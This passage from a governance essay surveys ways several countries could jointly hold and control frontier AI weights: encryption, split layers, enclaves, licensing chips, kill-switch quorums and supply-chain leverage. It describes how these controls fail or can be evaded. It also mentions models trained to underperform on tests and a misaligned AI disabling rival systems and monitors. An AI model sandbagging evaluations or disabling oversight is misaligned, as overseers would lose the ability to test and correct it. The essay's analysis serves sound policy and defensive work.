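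The method is still improving. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up softmax and similar steps by handling them all with the same two cryptographic operations. It ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, with 9–16% less communication while the model ran and keys 20–24% smaller. If the largest speed-up carried over to 70 billion parameters, the 32-hour answer would take about 21 hours. FuseFSS can work with secret weights, but it treats them as public by default because its main purpose is to hide the user's question. Its published speeds are therefore not a reliable guide to how fast a model would run under shared custody.

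### Giving each party different layers

A project could also keep a model's first layers in Canada and the next in Japan, and send every question through the member countries in turn. Nobody would hold the whole model. Each country would do ordinary arithmetic on its own part, which is far faster than calculating with shares. Existing systems that spread a 70-billion-parameter model over volunteers' computers have reached six tokens a second.

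But a thief could take Canada's layers in March and Japan's in June, then combine them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a defence for networks of volunteers, where an attacker might keep leaving and rejoining under new names until he has seen every part of the model. The defence regularly changes the weights in neighbouring layers so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together.

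In a simple model, the first layer might multiply its input by 6 and the second by 5, so the output is 30 times the input. The two parties pick a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 to get 12, and the second divides its weight by 2 to get 2.5. The output is still 30 times the input. They discard the 2 and later repeat the process with 4, which gives weights of 48 and 0.625. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 gets a model that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 30.

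Real layers need a random matrix, a square grid of numbers, instead of the 2. One party multiplies its weights by the matrix, and its neighbour multiplies its own weights by the inverse, which undoes the change. For Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns. In models of this kind, each layer's input also bypasses the layer and goes to the next one, so the matrices used on both sides of a party's layers affect its weights.

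Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to the Llama model and to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model half its size, with almost no effect on how well either predicted text. With one change every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3% longer to respond, used 0.1% more bandwidth and needed 10% more memory. They also combined Llama layers from different times and tried to repair the result with further training. The combined model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights, and repairing it took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard.

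That figure is less reassuring if the attacker is a state. If training a frontier model costs several hundred million dollars, many governments could afford 60% of that. The repair might also cost less for a model divided among nine countries, because it would have only eight boundaries in a much deeper model, while the experiment created a mismatch at every layer. All the tests ran on a single machine, so they provide little evidence about delays or attacks on a real network.

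The most serious problem is that the defence assumes no coalition holds every stage at once. This is reasonable for thousands of volunteers who each have a small fraction of the machines, but nine governments could combine their layers whenever they all agreed, and a few large states might together hold or seize every stage. The changing matrices would not stop them, because pieces from the same moment fit together.

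Emergency copies reduce the number of countries needed to assemble the model. With nine stages and no copies, all nine countries must cooperate to assemble the model, but any one of them can stop it. If each country also stores the next country's layers, five well-placed countries could assemble the model, and two neighbours could stop it by withdrawing.

Each party can also read its own layers, whereas a single Shamir share reveals nothing. A coalition with eight of the nine stages could try to train a replacement for the ninth, probably for much less than the cost of training a new model.

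This method has an advantage over encrypting a finished file because it can start with training. If Forethought's founders divided the layers from the first day, their contractor would never need a full copy. Long and colleagues trained small models this way, and it took only 1.6% longer. They warn, however, that if nobody can assemble a model, nobody can fully inspect it or easily disable it. The founders would have to agree in advance on how to test the model and who could stop it.

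### Letting the weights meet inside a chip

A secure enclave assembles the weights, but in a part of the chip that the machine's owner can't read. Everything that leaves this protected area looks like random data to the operator. The custodians can keep the key that unlocks the stored model divided among themselves and release their shares only to an enclave running a program they have approved.

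Custodians check the program by remote attestation. A custodian sends the chip a new random number. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint and the number together, using a secret key protected by the hardware. The custodian checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program, and uses the random number to confirm the reply isn't an old recording. If everything matches, the custodian sends their share of the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Once a quorum of custodians has sent their shares, the enclave rebuilds the decryption key and decrypts the weights.

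The approved program must not contain a command that exports the weights, so the custodians need people who can read its code. In principle, the same hardware could also require the custodians' approval for each new workload.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon already offer enclaves powerful enough for large language models (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared a 229-billion-parameter model's performance with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by about 1.5% on four of Nvidia's B200 chips and about 3% on eight. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters. The protection slowed training of smaller models by 10–13%, because chips exchange much more data during training and have to encrypt it. With poorly configured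 software, performance fell by 30–40%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured only the overhead of the protection and did not test whether it withstands attack. Their tests used one machine with eight chips. The weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill at least 16 B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and so would need at least two such machines. Asad and Grunseid expect protecting traffic between machines to be harder, but they did not measure it.

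With enclaves, custodians no longer have to trust the data centre's owner, but they must trust the chip's maker. Duddu and He acknowledge that all parties accept any attestation signed with the manufacturer's key. If someone at the manufacturer misused that key, an ordinary computer could pass itself off as an enclave, and the custodians would send it their shares.

In the B200 tests, the custodians would check signatures from both Intel, which made the main processor, and Nvidia. This helps if one company is dishonest, but not against the American government, which could order both to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. Nine custodians in nine countries would then count as one effective party. American enclaves are therefore weakest against the American takeover that Forethought fears.

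The host state also physically holds the machines. Thiergart and colleagues write that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. They also write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rely partly on a separate processor for their isolation, and that current designs can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Enclaves can also leak information indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes, and Duddu and He exclude such leaks from their analysis. Enclaves are therefore a good defence against a curious cloud employee or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, but a poor one against a government that has a laboratory and several months to attack the hardware.

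### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. Unlike ordinary AI chips, which can run almost any program, the module could only answer questions. It would have no operating system, and fixed circuits would separate the weights from the area that handles questions and answers. If it detected someone cutting or probing the case, it could erase itself.

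A simpler device is easier to check, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work. Gekker and colleagues suggest that such modules could support international agreements, and they aim to keep the performance loss below 10%. They think the full module is probably several years from production. Nobody has yet shown that a case can protect a powerful AI chip from a leading intelligence agency.

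Even a perfect case would not determine who holds the keys. In today's enclaves, the manufacturer holds them by default. An international project could have several countries generate the module's keys together and inspect samples of the finished chips. It would also need to require a quorum to approve software updates, because anyone who can change the module's software may be able to remove its protections.

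### One building or several countries

The SL5 draft does almost the opposite of dividing a model across borders. It requires each weight enclave, which is far larger than the secure enclave on a chip, to stay in a single building, and it allows no direct network connection between weight enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief inside couldn't send out the weights in a reasonable time. Any transfer that would exceed the limit has to go on encrypted disks.

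This works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The ten-megabit link from the earlier example would need 26 days to send Kimi K3's weights, but it can carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second. Dividing a model across countries removes this advantage. If each country passed on 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token, the same link could carry only about 76 tokens a second. Sigma's protocol would exchange about 58 gigabytes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, so one token would take almost 13 hours.

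A faster link would solve the traffic problem but weaken the protection against theft. At ten gigabits a second, nine countries could serve about 1,500 people at 50 tokens a second each, but a thief at one site could send out that country's ninth of Kimi K3's weights in about four minutes.

A single guarded building protects better against foreign spies because it gives them fewer places to attack, but the host state can seize everything in it. Dividing the weights across countries makes that harder, but requires permanent connections that spies can attack. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance links as an open question, even with several encryption devices in a row. They acknowledge that their rules may make training across several sites impossible, and mention couriers carrying updates once a day as one speculative alternative.

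The conflict is less severe for a model that few people use. Seventy-six tokens a second is enough for a small team running safety tests, so custodians could divide a dangerous model by layers and keep the slow links. They would still have to give up SL5's ban on connecting weight enclaves. Each country could also put its layers in secure enclaves, preferably with chips from different makers. A government that broke into its own site would then get only its own layers, and a foreign spy would have to get past both the building's security and the chip's. If each of nine hops took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take about seven and a half minutes plus computing time. Nobody has tested this combination on a frontier model, but it is probably the most promising design for a model that is too dangerous to leave in one country but still worth using.

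Secure enclaves are currently the only realistic choice for a commercial service with millions of users. Custodians who use them should assume that the host state could eventually obtain the weights.

| Method | Largest published test of running a model | Cost | Who could get the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | 13 billion parameters | Minutes to hours per token at 70 billion parameters (projected) | Enough parties to combine their shares, such as two of three in PUMA |
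| Divided layers with changing weights | 1 billion, simulated on one machine | About 3% more time, plus network delays | Any group that holds every stage at once |
| Secure enclaves | 397 billion, on one machine | About 1–3% of output with well-configured software | The chip's maker, a government that can compel it, or someone who defeats the chip |
| Secure weight module | None, only proposed | Goal of less than 10% | Whoever controls its keys and updates, or defeats the case |

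### Copying a model through its answers

None of these methods hides the model's answers, which can be used to copy its abilities. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the replies. This doesn't require access to the original weights, so the custodians' keys, shares and enclaves don't prevent it. Dong and colleagues say that PUMA doesn't protect against attacks based on a model's output, and Gekker and colleagues call the problem unsolved for many uses, even with a secure weight module. Attackers can sometimes learn about the weights themselves, too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the theft of weights through a model's programming interface among the known attacks.

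A bandwidth limit designed to protect the weights does little to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's outputs. A limit of ten megabits a second would still let out about 27 billion tokens of text a day. The imitation may lack abilities that the copier didn't think to ask about, but the copier would control it entirely and could run it without a quorum and leave out the original's safety training.

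The custodians can slow copying by limiting how many questions each user asks, looking for suspicious patterns, and returning only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or the probabilities of other words. But these measures also make the model less useful, and a government can spread its questions over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts. Restricting the model to a small group of vetted users would work better. However, partner countries may have joined the project mainly to use the model, and each country with broad access can collect answers to build its own copy.

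## Requiring joint approval to train, release or shut down

Under joint approval, a large training run starts only if a quorum of custodians signs for it, and stops if they don't keep signing. This limits what the machines may do, whereas encryption and enclaves limit who can read a model's weights. Researchers have described most of the parts of such a system in some detail.

### A training run from plan to expiry

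Suppose the company that develops AI for MacAskill's nine founders wants to train a model using 2 × 10^27 arithmetic operations. It has 300,000 chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, so the run will take 77 days.

The company first declares a plan listing the chips, the amount of computing, the training data, the tests along the way and the results that would make it stop training. Experts from each founder study the plan, and each founder signs or refuses. If starting a run requires the same quorum as decrypting the weights, the plan becomes a valid licence when the sixth founder signs.

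*Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, gives an idea of what the licence would contain: a model's identity, a computing budget, a period of validity and a policy. It points out that the budget has to be in units hardware can count, such as operations, tokens or running time. The chip would also have a built-in maximum that no licence could exceed, so even six corrupt founders couldn't authorise an unlimited run.

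The founders would be wise to grant the budget in parts. A 30-day licence would cover about 39% of this run, and the company would have to show its test results to get the next licence.

During the run, the chips count their operations. They constantly exchange partial results, so a simple running total would count some operations twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data, and pass the list of counts on with its results. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

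The company could also cheat by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as outside data. The proposed defence is to delay the use of outside data unless an auditor has confirmed it is genuine. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 this way would take at least 30 months.

If the founders lose confidence after the first month, they can let the licence expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner of the chips controls what information reaches them and could block a command to stop. But founders who change their minds the day after signing a licence must wait 29 days for it to expire, unless they also have a faster switch that the owner can't block. Weekly licences would shorten the wait but require more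 reviews. Data centres cut off from the internet could receive licences over one-way links, which let no data out.

Governments would also have to decide which runs need a licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only four of which set thresholds. Licensing or monitoring would begin at 10^22 operations under one of these four and at 10^25 under two others. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips could do 10^22 operations in about three days, so nine governments could not review every run of that size by hand. A threshold of 10^25 would leave them far fewer decisions, and they could use automatic rules for smaller runs.

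### A processor that can refuse

Petrie and colleagues propose enforcing such a licence with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would add a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions passing in both directions, check licences, count operations and block work that breaks the rules. The enclosure would surround it and the AI chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

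Enclaves now on sale can prove which program they are running. A flexHEG could also prove what a group of chips had done over several months, and stop them from doing more. Its design would be open source, so every government could inspect it for hidden controls.

The enclosure has to withstand a state that owns the chips and can experiment on them for years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has publicly established how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

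Ansari also describes an alternative in which thousands of tiny off-switches are spread across the chip, each checking the licence and controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many switches instead of one processor, but no single case would protect the switches.

### Releasing and updating the model

Once the model is trained, the founders may want to offer it to customers without letting anyone copy it. To do this, they would sign a second kind of licence, which names the finished version, the data centres that may run it, the safeguards it must have and an end date. The training chips would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. If a filter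 against biological weapons proved easy to evade, the founders could refuse to renew the licence until the company fixed it.

Once a model's weights are published, the parties can't undo the release by refusing to renew their approval. Publishing weights should therefore require more signatures than a training run, as well as a waiting period in which outsiders can look for problems. For example, the founders might require eight signatures and a 60-day wait.

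Suppose engineers find a fault two weeks after the model is released. Even a small correction changes the weights, so the licence for the old version doesn't cover the new one. If every correction needed approval from six governments, customers would use a faulty model for days or weeks. But if the company could make any change without approval, it could turn an approved model into a dangerous one.

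A reasonable compromise would be to approve small changes in advance if the new version uses little extra computing and passes the same automatic tests. The computing limit alone is not enough, because removing a model's safety training can take very little computing. The tests could also miss problems if a developer has trained the model to underperform on them, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem. The founders would therefore need the power to withdraw an updated version quickly.

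### Fixed rules and power over particular users

A fixed rule treats every user alike. For example, every chip might stop a training run at 10^27 operations until the model had passed a particular test. With discretionary power, the custodians could renew one company's licence and refuse its competitor's.

Fixed rules are harder to abuse than human discretion, but a chip can enforce only what it can measure. A model that searches hospital software for flaws does much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A human investigator could find out who the user is and have the licence withdrawn, but the power to withdraw licences would also let a government cut off a newspaper or an opposition party.

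A rule can also single out a party without naming it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that a controlling majority could slow down a type of chip or model that one country mainly uses.

They discuss two protections. A baseline, somewhat like a bill of rights, would guarantee that chips without a licence could still work in small groups, or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. However, nobody could force owners to install a corrected baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent. A ratchet would allow rules to become looser but never stricter. Owners would have less to fear from future governments, but the custodians couldn't respond to a danger they had missed.

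For most chips, fixed rules with a generous baseline are probably better. The custodians could reserve discretionary licences for the few largest runs, where experts have time to read the plan and the company has time to contest a refusal.

### Who signs the firmware

All these rules would be in the guarantee processor's firmware, the basic software that runs the device. Anyone who can replace the firmware could delete the licence check.

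A group of governments would sign a flexHEG's firmware, rather than the manufacturer as on ordinary chips. The factory would store the governments' public keys in each processor during assembly. When an update arrives, the processor calculates its digital fingerprint and checks each signature against the stored keys. It installs the update once it has valid signatures from k different governments in the group.

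If Germany's key were stolen, the other founders could sign an update that replaced it. But a chip would still accept the stolen key until the update was installed, and its owner might prefer not to install it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each licence specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. Chips with older firmware would then stop when their current licence ran out. With 30-day licences, replacing a key would take up to 30 days.

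Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign new rules. They expect major states to insist on a veto, and a bloc of smaller countries could share one key. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that the member least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. If eight founders wanted to lower the threshold for safety tests and the United States didn't, the threshold would stay the same.

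### What exists so far

Ansari rated joint cryptographic control of training runs "speculative" in April 2026, the lowest of four levels of readiness, and found no prototype. Nobody appears to have published one since. The open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the signatures would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

Joint approval has worked in a much smaller trial. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a system that let both sides approve or deny each computation. This 2-of-2 quorum suits safety tests in which the developer wants to hide the weights and the tester wants to hide the questions. But the trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download, so neither side had a valuable secret to lose. The trial also involved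 putting questions to a finished model, so it provides little evidence about a training run on 300,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat.

The flexHEG designers hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That now looks unachievable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding the hardware to the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A manufacturer that started today would therefore finish the transition between late 2030 and late 2034.

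Governments that wanted joint approval sooner would have to rely on cloud providers, which can already refuse or suspend a customer. A provider could promise to start a very large job only after checking six governments' signatures. This would need ordinary software and a contract, and could probably be ready in months. However, the provider could ignore the signatures, and a developer that owned its data centres wouldn't need the provider at all. Modified firmware for existing chips would be somewhat stronger, because many chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but it would still depend on the chips' limited physical security.

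### Why starting and stopping need different quorums

A training run should require approval from many custodians to start but only a few to stop, because a needless delay wastes only money and time, while a dangerous run may cause irreversible harm.

A blocking group can stop the run by withholding its signatures, both with expiring licences and with the signed messages in Bostrom's proposal. If any three of the nine founders should be able to stop it, renewal must require seven signatures. If any single founder should be able to stop it, renewal must require all nine.

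Two proposals illustrate the choice. If each founding country's leader can use the kill switches in Forethought's plan alone, the stopping quorum is one.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan, would put most frontier computing in a few closely watched facilities under a new international organisation. About 30% of the member states, or three out of nine, could together switch off computing hardware, though the plan allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half. The low threshold would prevent a group of states from protecting a dangerous project by declining to act, while still preventing any one state from using the switch alone.

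The plan extends an idea from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect a state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage by its rivals. As a last resort, a country with long-range missiles could still force a shutdown without the others' approval by bombing a data centre, though this would risk war. The data centres would be in remote places to limit casualties.

### False alarms, blackmail and sabotage

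Suppose each founder has a 5% chance each year of demanding a stop by mistake, perhaps because of bad intelligence, and a 50% chance of recognising a real danger in time. If the founders judge independently, the risks are as follows.

| Founders needed to stop | Chance of a false stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every founder has a switch) | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7% | 98% |
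| 3 (the 30% rule) | 0.8% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 50% |

These figures exaggerate false stops for the higher quorums, because they count mistakes that happen months apart. Even with this exaggeration, requiring a second founder removes about four fifths of the false stops and makes the switch only slightly less likely to work in a real emergency. Requiring a third is harder to judge, because it removes almost nine tenths of the remaining false stops but raises the chance of missing a real danger from 2% to 9%. Two founders would be better for an experimental training run, and three for a service that hospitals and banks depend on.

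Blackmail is a greater worry with individual switches. Once the project's models run a large part of the economy, New Zealand's government could threaten to turn them off unless it received a larger share of the profits. The other countries might refuse, but they would be risking their own economies. Under the 30% rule, New Zealand would need two partners, which would make the threat harder to organise and keep secret, though three countries with a common grievance could still make it.

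The founders could weaken the threat by limiting how long a stop lasts. For example, one founder could pause a model for 24 hours, and three could extend the pause to 30 days. A country that noticed something alarming would then have a day to convince two others, and a blackmailer could threaten only a day's interruption. The project would also have to limit how often one founder can use the pause, or a government could renew it every day.

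A saboteur could trigger the off-switch at the wrong time. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each founder's switch, the chance of capturing at least one of nine is 61%, and the chance of capturing at least three is 5%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of how to protect an off-switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI (one with harmful goals) that wants to shut down other AI systems. A model that could disable every rival, including those its operators use to monitor it, would be in a much stronger position.

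A founder could also be the saboteur. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Its competitors' chips would stop when their firmware expired, while its own would keep running. This attack is easiest when every signature is necessary, which is another reason not to give each founder a veto over renewal.

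A switch can also fail when the founders need it. Guards at an American data centre could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the cable. If the chips instead shut down when their authorisation expires, the guards would have to break the chips' protections to keep them running.

MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. Many governments fear American ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that after Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, foreign reaction centred on American control of a "kill switch". MacAskill suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the project's chips and can destroy them if others break the agreement. No founder could then shut down the whole project, which would reduce the scope for blackmail. But a founder with 2% of the chips could hardly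 stop a dangerous model, and a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware instead of causing a day's interruption.

### When a signatory doesn't answer

Suppose renewing the licence requires seven of nine signatures. On day 30 of the training run, six founders sign and one refuses. The other two don't answer, because one government has just collapsed and hackers have disabled the other's signing equipment.

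If a founder's failure to respond counts as a vote to stop, the chips halt even though only one founder objected. This is the safest default for a training run. It is less disruptive than it sounds, because developers regularly save their progress and the company could resume a week later from the last saved version. But anyone who can keep three founders from responding can stop the project.

If silence counts as approval, the run continues unless three founders formally object. Elections and broken equipment then wouldn't interrupt it. But somebody who wanted the run to continue could jam the objectors' messages, and the data centre's owner could keep the objections from reaching the chips. Because messages can be blocked, hardware can't reliably enforce this default, just as it can't rely on a command to stop.

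A timed fallback is probably best for most purposes. Five signatures might extend the old licence once, for 14 days, without increasing the total computing budget. In the example, the six willing founders could keep the run going while the missing two restored contact. After 14 days, the chips would stop unless seven had signed. The founder who refused would have two weeks to persuade others, and the majority couldn't postpone the decision indefinitely.

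Aarne and Petrie propose a similar arrangement for the firmware, in which all approvers would have to sign new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones if negotiations failed. They point out two weaknesses. If there are only three approvers, any two can still threaten to let everything expire. Some approvers might also agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. A possible defence, which needs more research, is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign two conflicting versions.

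The fallback could be milder than a complete shutdown. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips with an expired licence drop to 1% of their normal performance. That would be enough to save files and run a few tests, but would make a frontier training run too slow to be practical. A model in public use would need a gentler fallback, because a hospital that relies on it would still need it if approval were delayed, for example while a coalition government was being formed. The founders could choose a different fallback for each kind of decision.

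| Decision | What happens if too few founders answer |
|---|---|
| Start a training run | It doesn't start |
| Continue a training run | One short extension, then a stop |
| Keep serving an approved model | Several weeks at the current scale, then a basic service |
| Publish the weights | They stay secret |
| Stop a model in an emergency | Two or three requests are enough, whatever the others do |

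Frequent renewals make the choice of quorum more important. If each founder misses one renewal in a hundred and renewal is monthly, requiring all nine signatures gives a 66% chance of at least one accidental stop in a year. If only seven of the nine must sign, the chance is about 0.1%.

### Chips without the controls

A licence has no effect on chips that don't check for one. A group of 100,000 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 290 days. Companies have already bought far more AI chips than that, and none of them would stop when a licence expired.

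Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips based on manufacturers' records. They expect high coverage because fairly few companies own most of the chips and keep them in large data centres, but they think proving that no government has a secret data centre would be very difficult. Inspectors would then visit registered sites at random to check that the chips were still there and that nobody had joined them into a large unregistered cluster. Owners could send some chips back for new hardware. The registration threshold could be low, since keeping a list is cheap, and ordinary gaming chips could probably be exempt.

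Retrofitting existing hardware is faster than waiting for a new generation of chips. The most promising part to replace is probably the network card, which carries data between a chip and the rest of the cluster. A guarantee processor on the card could encrypt and count the traffic. However, an owner could remove it more easily than circuits inside the chip, so the retrofit would also need a sealed enclosure and regular inspections.

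An owner may claim that some chips broke or disappeared in transit. If the missing chips had flexHEGs, the custodians could make them useless anywhere by refusing to renew their licences. The custodians would have to find any older chips. As algorithms improve, the custodians may also have to lower the maximum size of cluster that owners can run without inspection.

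## Separating the supply chain across countries

No country makes a leading AI chip alone. American companies design it, a Taiwanese factory prints its circuits with Dutch machines, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory. This division of labour works a little like joint control, because several governments can each interrupt the supply of new chips. It does much less to restrain a country that already has the chips it needs.

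### Who can withhold what

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. Factories print the most advanced logic with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The research site MacroPolo lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of these machines, which cost over $150 million each and take 18 months to build.

Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins logic chips to memory.

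The three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites early estimates that SK Hynix supplies 60–70% of the memory for Nvidia's newest chips and Samsung supplies 20–30%. If those estimates are right, South Korea could cut off at least 80% of the memory for those chips.

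Spare capacity matters as well as market share. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If a logic factory closed, they could outbid phone makers for capacity at another, but they would find almost no spare memory to buy if a memory factory closed.

Some of the materials come from China, which refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals have many uses, including in the magnets of precision motors. Finished chips then need sites and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI computing's power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch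 AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who could cut it off | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | New factory capacity |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Sales of finished chips, at once |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | New chips, after about 16 weeks |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | New chips, after about 8 weeks |
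| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | New chips, after about 8 weeks |
| Rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | New equipment, once stockpiles run out |
| Power and sites | Local utilities and landowners | The host state | Chips already installed |

The delays assume that factories finish the work already under way and hold no spare parts.

### Next year's chips and this year's

Most of these suppliers can cut off the supply of future chips, but chips already delivered keep working unless the hardware checks for a licence. Electricity is the main exception, because cutting it off stops existing chips too, but the host state controls it. Foreign suppliers can therefore weaken a host state that seizes a data centre, but they can't switch the data centre off.

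Suppliers could quickly weaken a founder of an international project that seized one of its data centres. Suppose the seized data centre is as large as any in the world, and every supplier then refuses to sell the founder more chips. The largest data centre elsewhere keeps doubling its computing capacity every seven months, the trend Epoch AI has found since August 2024. About 5% of the seized chips fail each year, and better algorithms help everyone equally.

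| Months after the cut-off | Seized data centre | Largest data centre elsewhere | Seized as a share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 97 | 181 | 54% |
| 12 | 95 | 328 | 29% |
| 18 | 93 | 594 | 16% |
| 24 | 90 | 1,077 | 8% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from other countries' growth. If their largest data centre only doubled in size each year, the seized one would still be 23% as large as theirs after two years. Comparing the seized data centre with the whole world's computing power gives a result close to the table's. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and two more years of growth at that rate would cut the seized data centre's share by 90%.

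But with the 300,000 chips in the earlier licensing example, the founder could repeat the 77-day training run about nine times in those two years. It could also keep running any model it had seized, at almost the original speed. Better algorithms would let it train stronger models on the same machines, even as it fell behind its rivals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that countries that fail inspection lose access to new chips. This penalty would worry a government that wants to be at the frontier in 2030, but it probably wouldn't deter one that thinks it can win a decisive advantage in six months.

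### How Washington can block foreign suppliers

The supply chain has fewer independent parties than its spread across countries would suggest. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. The rule can also cover goods from a foreign factory if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is a product of American technology.

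Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip contains no American parts, but the factory etches it with machines from California. If the US foreign direct product rule covers the chip or the customer, the factory needs an American licence to deliver the order. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule gives the US government a veto over most of the industry. The government used that veto against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

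In December 2024 the US government extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory from South Korea. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month, before the controls effectively closed the Chinese market. The government also extended its controls to foreign-made chipmaking machines, including some whose only link to American technology is a chip inside them. It exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, such as the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's sales to China therefore depend mainly on Dutch licences. But Washington can withdraw the exemption, and ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

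The effective number of parties depends on who is trying to cut off whom. If the United States wants to stop China from getting chips, it may not need any other country's agreement, in which case the chain has one effective party. If other countries want to stop the United States, several governments each have a veto in theory, because the rule lets the United States forbid a foreign company's sales but not compel them. None of these governments has tested its veto. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

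A government that restricts chip exports can also lift the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Other countries in the supply chain would have little say in whether to allow those exports.

Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect shipments diverted through other countries, but provide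 no way to do either.

### Nexperia

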